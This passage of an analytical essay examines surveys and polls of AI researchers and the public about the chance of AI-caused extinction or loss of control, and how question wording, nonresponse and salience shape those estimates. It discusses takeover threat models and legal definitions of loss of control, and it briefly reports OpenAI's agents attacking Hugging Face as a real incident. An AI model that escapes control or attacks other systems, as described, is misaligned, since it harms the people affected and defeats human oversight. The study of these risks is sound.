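| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the danger at 5%, that researchers put it at 16% on average, or that between 38% and 51% of them give it at least a 10% chance. (In one passage Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%", but that can't be right for the question about control. If 51% of respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

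A hypothetical example shows how these headline figures fit together. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, and four of the ten would have given at least 10%. The two highest answers account for most of the mean, which would be 5.5% without them. The real answers were distributed similarly, with most researchers thinking the danger small but not negligible and a minority thinking it very large. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

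People also tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. That seems to have happened between 2023 and 2024. Across the three direct questions combined, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Concern probably increased a little, but it would be misleading to say that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled.

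The wording of the question matters about as much as the choice of statistic. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, since people might also use it as a weapon. A disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in general, yet respondents gave higher answers when asked about loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so the contradiction is in the group's answers rather than any individual's. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine, much as naming a danger makes the public more likely to say they fear it.

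The question about long-run effects produced the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five possibilities, four of which were not disasters. One might expect it to produce the highest, since it assumed that extremely capable machines would exist, and an "extremely bad" effect could include things other than extinction or disempowerment.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. In 2023 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but when they were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. They accept that even an average over many experts may be a poor guide to the truth when small changes in a question change the answers this much.

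People who repeat the results sometimes change their meaning. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. His summary leaves out disempowerment, which the survey question included. A researcher who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines would have counted that outcome too, so nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10% is extinction.

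The word "catastrophic" can cover an even wider range of outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. That is far short of human extinction, so these estimates are less alarming than they first sound next to AI Impacts' results.

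### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which a UCL team asked researchers what they cared about, rather than for forecasts. The team ran the survey in June and July 2024, emailing 99,516 authors of AI papers posted on a public preprint site, and analysed 4,260 responses. The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers.

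The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and no category dominated. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That figure leaves out some answers that were close to worries about takeover. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. An answer could belong to more than one category, so at most 8.4% of respondents raised any of the three. Even 8.4% would be a small minority, but malicious use, the most common worry, was only slightly more common.

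O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that long-term and speculative risks receive. It is good evidence that most researchers don't think of such risks first. But the UCL team asked for a ranking, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction, could honestly answer "misinformation" to the UCL team and "10%" to AI Impacts.

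When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making it easier to spread false information, according to Portfolio. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals, the shares were 46% and 43%. In both surveys, researchers were more worried about misinformation than about AI escaping human control.

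An October 2026 poll found the same combination. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, another 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power, and fewer chose AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. The sample is tiny and the two questions covered different periods, so the exact shares don't mean much.

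The two surveys are compatible, but the gap between them is a little strange. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying, and who ranked worries by expected harm, would put extinction ahead of misinformation. As with the American voters who called extinction likely but did not make AI a political priority, some researchers may think the danger is distant, and others may have said 10% only because they were asked for a number. In 2023, only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

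Other answers from 2023 also suggest concern without much urgency. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who read it, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 30% thought it less valuable. On a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. So some researchers probably take the risk seriously but believe the public worries for the wrong reasons.

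Researchers disagree partly about how capable AI will become. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### Who declined to answer

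Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. If other researchers refused for the same reason, the results overstate concern in the field.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the survey's framing. They note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and complain that it treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for a single probability reveals little about how uncertain researchers are and keeps them from describing the risk in their own terms.

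Grace and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. But one of their questions also let respondents predict that AI's effects would be extremely good. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 38% still gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Mentioning extinction in the direct questions probably raised the answers somewhat, but it can't explain most of the concern.

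It is harder to rule out that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by telling people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". It then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, but 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 58% of all respondents who did. The share was 48% among respondents with at least twenty years in their field.

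Researchers who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. If they were also more likely to take the survey, their answers would have pushed the results up. But only about a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, so most were not committed campaigners.

These checks are reassuring about who replied, but AI Impacts could not find out the views of people who ignored its emails. The emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a researcher who disliked the project could recognise it and decline, as Dietterich did.

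In 2023, 47% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 31% of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted. That would be a large correction, but the concern would still be common. It would be rare only if almost none of the researchers who didn't reply shared it.

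Response rates have fallen with each survey. The 2024 survey's organisers think it also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Many of the loudest warnings of 2026 came from people at those companies.

The UCL survey is no better protected against self-selection. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it. Respondents were not paid, and the paper acknowledges that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Researchers who think extinction is a silly subject might skip a survey about it, but those preoccupied with extinction might also skip one about social impacts.

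### How much depends on who is asked

The result of one of the earliest surveys of this kind depended on who was asked. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups about the long-run effects of human-level AI, and 170 people replied. On average they gave an 18% chance to an "extremely bad" effect, described in the question as an existential catastrophe. The 72 respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average of 24%, while the 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors gave 8%. A different mix of respondents would therefore have produced a quite different overall average.

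Later surveys of researchers vary nearly as much. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016, in which the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of respondents to a survey of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The other 64% disagreed, even though they were asked only whether this was plausible.

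A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median estimate of 25%, two and a half times the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. These leaders have studied the danger more closely than most AI researchers, but people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to go into AI safety, which probably raises the median. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median of only 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, though that question did not include disempowerment.

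Some experts refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control by 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. AI Impacts asked its respondents for a percentage, so researchers who held that last view had to skip the question or guess. More than 90% of the people who saw each question in 2023 answered it, so the survey's averages may include guesses from people who would rather have said they didn't know.

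## Which claims became respectable, and which did not?

A person who takes AI takeover seriously may think only that it could happen, or may think that everyone will die unless governments ban superintelligence. By late 2026 the idea that AI might escape human control had entered official reports and the law. The idea that it would probably kill everyone had not. Five claims cover most of the range, roughly from weakest to strongest:

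1. AI systems could escape human control.
2. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
3. The chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years is above 10%.
4. Extinction is the default result of building superintelligence.
5. An international treaty should halt development.

The order is approximate because claims about what to do don't follow directly from claims about what will happen. Someone may want a treaty even if they think extinction is unlikely, or may expect extinction and think no treaty would work.

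### Loss of control in official documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. According to the report, "some experts" think the result could be extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. The report concludes that current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind, but it came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

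This definition is broader than takeover because it includes disasters that people could recover from at great expense. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill everyone, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people might survive in a world where they no longer mattered and had no way to change that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a slightly different test, requiring "no clear path to regaining control". It also covers passive loss of control, which the international report's chapter on the subject does not.

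In SB 53, the transparency law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, the California legislature finds that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

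A program that escaped its developer and destroyed a billion dollars' worth of data would qualify, even if engineers shut it down the next day. Developers must also tell the state within 15 days if they discover that a loss of control has caused death or injury. The law does not define "loss of control", and neither its findings nor its definitions mention extinction. A company can therefore comply fully with the law even if no one there believes that takeover is possible.

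### What the 2023 statement leaves out

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability or timeframe. Someone could sign it believing the risk was 1% or 50%, and that extinction might come this decade or next century. The statement doesn't mention takeover either, so a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus.

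The vagueness was partly deliberate. A news report reposted by TechYes described the statement as "trimmed short to make it as broadly acceptable as possible". Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed while working at OpenAI, later put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 20%, according to Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Someone who put the chance at 1% could also have signed the statement honestly.

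A person can support work on the problem without believing much about it, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers did. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, invited him to advise a new institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he was as worried as Tsimerman. Lowering the chance of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average.

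Summaries of the statement were often stronger than the statement itself. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Michigan Public (2023) reported a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". But people can give two dangers similar priority without thinking them equally likely. A government, for example, might spend as much on the less likely one because nobody else was working on it.

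Some experts reject even the ranking. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared an AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions with a virus doing the same. "The worry is the virus," he told Broad and Metz (2026) in *AI could possibly end humanity*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is more concerned about companies putting unreliable AI into nuclear facilities. She thinks people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED survey of experts. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor SB 53 places extinction from AI beside nuclear war.

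### How far support for a weak claim carries

In one interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI killing everyone at 20% and the chance of "some sort of catastrophe" at about 70%. The second number couldn't sensibly be lower than the first, because killing everyone is a catastrophe, and a claim can't be more probable than another claim it entails.

This also limits how much an endorsement of the weaker claim can support the stronger one. Suppose a county has 1,000 old bridges, of which 200 are cracked, and 20 of the cracked ones will collapse within a year. No bridge collapses without cracking first. An inspector reports a crack in 90% of the cracked bridges and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. That makes 180 correct reports and 80 false alarms. If she is no better at spotting cracks that lead to a collapse than other cracks, 18 of the 180 correct reports are about bridges that will collapse.

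| | Before her report | After her report | If the crack were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is cracked | 20% | 69% | 100% |
| The bridge will collapse within a year | 2% | 6.9% | 10% |

Her report more than triples the probability that the commuter should give to a collapse, so it is evidence for the stronger claim. But evidence that the bridge is cracked, however strong, can't raise that probability above 10%, because nine in ten cracked bridges stay up. To go higher, the commuter needs to know how bad the crack is. Similarly, someone who thinks that one in ten permanent losses of control would end in extinction could be certain that people will lose control of AI and still put the chance of extinction through loss of control at only 10%. The official documents contain only the weaker claim, that people might lose control.

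An endorser's choice of words can matter too. If the commuter asks the inspector whether the bridge will collapse, and she replies only that it has a crack, he might reasonably guess that she doesn't expect a collapse. But the people who endorsed the 2023 statement signed a text that someone else had written to attract as many signatures as possible, so we can infer little from their signatures about whether they accepted or rejected anything stronger.

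### More than one chance in ten

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic claimed that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. This claim combines an outcome, a probability and a deadline, and it soon appeared in headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Other well-known estimates sound similar but often differ in the outcome or the deadline. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* repeats five of them from a Business Insider report on AI safety experts.

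| Expert | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 15% | Catastrophe or extinction | Next several decades |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% | Catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime |
| David Krueger | Over 50% | Extinction | Potentially within five years |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% | Extinction | Next ten years |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Extinction | Next century, unless humanity changes course |

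Only Soares clearly agrees with Hubinger's claim, though Krueger probably does too. Gleave may not, since he gives just 5% for the next few years. Yampolskiy gives by far the highest probability, but he could still think the next decade is fairly safe. A sixth expert, Andreas Kirsch, thinks a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without adequate precautions. He considers extinction possible but gives no probability for it.

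All six work on AI safety, and Business Insider cautioned that they may not represent the wider field. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys give at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but most of the questions set no deadline. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, which did set one, Playtech reports that 30.4% of the 103 respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But a major risk could be much less than extinction, and the question was about a system that could already improve itself.

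So by late 2026 an expert could defend Hubinger's claim in public, but there is no good evidence that most experts believed it. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles", though it would sound much stranger in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no percentage in its chapter on loss of control, and calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

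Mother Jones judged in November that the idea of AI overthrowing a government within six months "remains an outlier", even among people who fear takeover. The autumn's most alarming statements are consistent with that. Krueger thought people might lose control of advanced AI that year or the next, and Paul Christiano had given a similar warning, but neither said he expected it that soon. Losing control is also a weaker claim than extinction, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) blurs the difference by quoting Christiano on loss of control under a headline about extinction.

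### Extinction by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligence "with our current methods and our current understanding, it would go catastrophically wrong". Soares, the institute's president, argues in a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone would die.

This claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it sets no date. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence would be 90% likely to cause extinction but has only a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. Multiplying the two gives a 4.5% chance of extinction from it by then, well below Hubinger's figure. Someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving in that time, and only a 20% chance of then killing everyone within the decade, gets 12%. That is above Hubinger's figure, although this person thinks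 superintelligence would probably be safe. Many researchers have doubts about its arrival. According to Alliancy, 69.6% in the Cybernews poll thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough.

Yann LeCun rejects the claim altogether and thinks the biggest danger is a few companies controlling everyone's information. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Broad and Metz that the discussion is still framed as it was before deep learning took off, and that he disagrees with that framing. Broad and Metz report that many of the world's top researchers consider such fears "wildly overblown". The Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times called the belief that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion, and added that even some who think AI could destroy humanity consider the probability low.

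Neither newspaper cited a survey for these judgements, but the available numbers mostly support them. All the experts Business Insider quoted worked on AI safety, yet only Yampolskiy was close to certain of extinction. In the Cybernews poll, 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, while 48.5% expected a good one. "Fringe" fairly describes near-certainty about extinction, but not the belief that the chance is at least 10%.

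### A ban in committee

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies would have to stop training the most advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

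The House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions capable of "destroying or disempowering humanity". That is much closer to describing a takeover than anything in SB 53. But the definition describes what a system could do, not what it would do by default, so a legislator could vote for the ban while thinking extinction unlikely. Sanders also objects to the harm AI could do to jobs and the power it gives a handful of companies, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

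An American law would not bind China or any other country, so some people want a treaty. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty would do far more for safety in the short term than mathematicians could, but he means one that slows development, not one that halts it. Even that could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

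Slowing AI development has much more support than stopping it. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, while a quarter preferred the current pace. CBS News found that the American public also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. OpenAI has proposed raising the limits on its systems' intelligence as safety techniques improve, which would eventually allow what Sanders wants to prohibit.

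The Trump administration opposes far milder measures, and one of the president's executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model. In November both versions of the bill were still in committee. Sanders planned to revive his when the new Congress met in January.

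## Did concern rise because of evidence or because of salience?

Concern about AI takeover surged in 2023 and again in September 2026. Both times, AI had recently become more capable and the news was full of warnings, so the surges alone can't show whether people were responding to evidence or to salience, meaning how readily the subject came to mind.

If people were following the evidence, their concern should rise as AI becomes more capable or harder to control. It should rise first among those who understand the technology and persist after the news moves on. If salience was responsible, concern should rise and fall with news coverage and change most among people who know least about AI. ChatGPT's release is a poor test because it was both a technical advance and an enormous news story. Periods when AI kept improving but the headlines stopped are a better test.

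### How a danger comes to seem likely

People often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first for most of the letters, although all five are more common in third place. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, like "ask". The habit usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but it misleads people when something else makes the examples memorable.

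There has been no AI takeover for people to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of unprecedented events by how easily they can imagine a convincing story that ends in the event. They did not test this part of their theory, but appealed to experiences that readers might recognise, such as temporarily thinking accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a vivid film about it.

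The same habit can make people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of flood plains that found people had trouble taking seriously any flood worse than those they had lived through. So low salience may have kept concern about AI too low before 2023, and a later rise caused by salience could have brought people closer to the truth.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how this habit can spread alarm through a society. A striking event leads a few people to say they are worried. Others, who know little about the subject, assume that the worried people have good reasons and start worrying too. A few have doubts but keep quiet, or join in, because they don't want to seem stupid or callous. Newcomers then hear only alarm and can't tell who is sincere. Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more plausible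 and more people speak about it. Activists can start this process deliberately or speed it up.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump containing 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers ran frightening stories about residents' health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests, and her group once took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody proved the contamination had posed a significant risk to anyone.

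But an availability cascade can also spread a true claim. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss neglected problems, and they cite the struggle for black civil rights as one example. They add that a cascade can also persuade people that a serious danger is harmless. So evidence that concern about AI spread this way would not show that the concern is mistaken.

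### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT came out and again in autumn 2023, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Grace and colleagues compare the answers.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment: median, mean | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
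| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it: median, mean | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run effect: mean | 14% | 9% |

Researchers now expected machines to overtake people 13 years sooner, but their estimates of the danger hardly changed, and one fell. If months of headlines about extinction had frightened researchers, these estimates should have risen. Only 149 people answered the general question about extinction in 2022, so a real rise of up to about four percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but a large rise would probably have been visible.

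The difference makes sense if researchers were responding to evidence. They could learn a lot from ChatGPT and GPT-4 about how fast AI was improving, but very little about whether a much more capable system would resist control. Their views about the consequences of such systems also stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

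The years before 2022 are harder to explain. AI improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, yet the expected date moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 also gave a date of 2060. Perhaps progress had roughly matched their expectations until ChatGPT surprised them, or perhaps they, too, reconsidered only once everyone was talking about AI.

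Their forecasts for particular tasks give that suspicion some support. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Researchers expected AI to be able to do most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift in the overall forecast is surprisingly large given how little the task forecasts changed, and part of it may have been a change of mood.

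The next survey, in December 2024, provides a better test, because by then the public alarm had faded. According to Portfolio, researchers' date for machines outperforming people had moved another five years closer, to 2042. Their estimates of extinction or disempowerment had also risen slightly. Over almost the same period, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity fell from 43% to 36%. Researchers and the public had lived through the same news, and the better-informed group became more worried as AI improved while the other became less worried. (The lower response rate in 2024 may explain some of the researchers' increase, however.)

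### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both gave the speed of progress as the reason for their concern. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but "Obviously, I no longer think that." Bengio told a US Senate hearing that July that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, who had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He said they now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

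Salience is a poor explanation for Bengio's change of mind. A long argument with a student on his research group's mailing list had already drawn his attention to the subject without alarming him. He became alarmed after the technology improved.

But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and a conversation with a surprisingly clever machine is both evidence and a vivid experience. Some of Hinton's later warnings are also the kind of story Tversky and Kahneman had in mind. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes him saying AI could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people". This answers the objection that software can't act in the physical world, but it also makes a disaster easier to picture.

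Many of Hinton and Bengio's colleagues also came to expect human-level AI sooner, but did not raise their estimates of the chance of extinction. Faster progress makes the danger more urgent because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. It alarms people only if they think the systems will be hard to control.

### When the headlines stopped

The fall in public concern during 2024 looks much more like an effect of salience. AI did not become weaker that year, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. A year without a disaster should have reassured people only slightly, since few of the people who warned about AI in 2023 had predicted one so soon.

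Salience can't explain everything, because concern never fell below about a third of the public and recovered before the warnings returned to the front pages. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control. The questions were new, so the results can't establish a rise, but fear was already widespread 11 months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

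Concern also didn't always spread from informed people to the public. In spring 2023, nearly half of Americans were already worried about AI ending humanity, while researchers' estimates of the risk were about the same as the year before. In 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter about slowing development two months before the public alarm of September, but public concern had risen again before they signed.

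### Three resignations

Three researchers who left AI companies gave similar warnings but received very different amounts of attention. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the view counts of their posts on X in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Date | Who resigned | Views |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
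| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Over 100 million within days |

These counts are approximate. They cover different lengths of time, X counts views rather than readers, and Fortune says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article, though an editor checked it. But Coxon's warning drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, a gap far too large for these problems to explain.

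Expertise can't explain the difference in attention either. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, and Sharma had worked on Anthropic's safeguards. Few people had heard of Coxon. If attention depended on how much a person knew about the danger, Leike should have had the largest audience.

Some of the difference may still reflect evidence, because after Sharma resigned, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other insiders spoke out, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's successes in mathematics had dried the ground out. Of these two, only the attack was evidence about control, since success in mathematics shows that AI is capable but not that it is hard to control.

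Lambert also thinks that fear attracts attention and that people took advantage of the moment. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted his warning. Lambert suspects, without proof, that Coxon also asked advocacy groups in advance to share it. But he believes that Coxon was sincere and that nobody expected the warning to spread so far. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no obvious reason to defend the campaign.

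Lichtenberg points to the anger many Americans felt about data centres by September 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst about its products, but the cost of electricity is not evidence of whether AI will escape control.

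Repeating the warning had not been enough. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, several of whom worked for campaigning organisations, wrote that messages about extinction had not produced "sustained mobilization". They thought people avoided thinking about death, found it hard to connect such a vast danger to their own lives, and worried more about nearer harms such as job losses. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's claim that a cascade needs an audience that is ready for it. By September the audience was ready, partly because of real incidents and partly for reasons unrelated to the danger.

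View counts measure attention, not belief. Many of the people who saw Coxon's posts may already have agreed with him, and others may have remained unconvinced.

### What happens when people hear a warning

Experiments can test more directly whether warnings change people's minds. In the first half of 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments in which some people read news headlines about existential risk from AI and others read nothing. On a five-point scale, those who read the headlines rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing an existential disaster. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

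Random assignment makes this good evidence that the headlines caused the increase. A few headlines contain very little argument, so salience is a natural explanation, although some readers may reasonably have taken them as a sign that experts were worried. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, which the headlines had not mentioned. A general feeling that AI is dangerous would explain this better than specific evidence would. However, the effect was weaker in the third experiment and may have been due to chance.

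*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined a much longer encounter with the argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference.

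The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. Those who had heard least about the subject moved the most. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
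|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the argument, since those who already knew it had little to learn from it. But vivid stories should also affect newcomers most, and Kuran and Sunstein note that people with plenty of information of their own may resist a cascade. The fall among the self-described experts came from two people.

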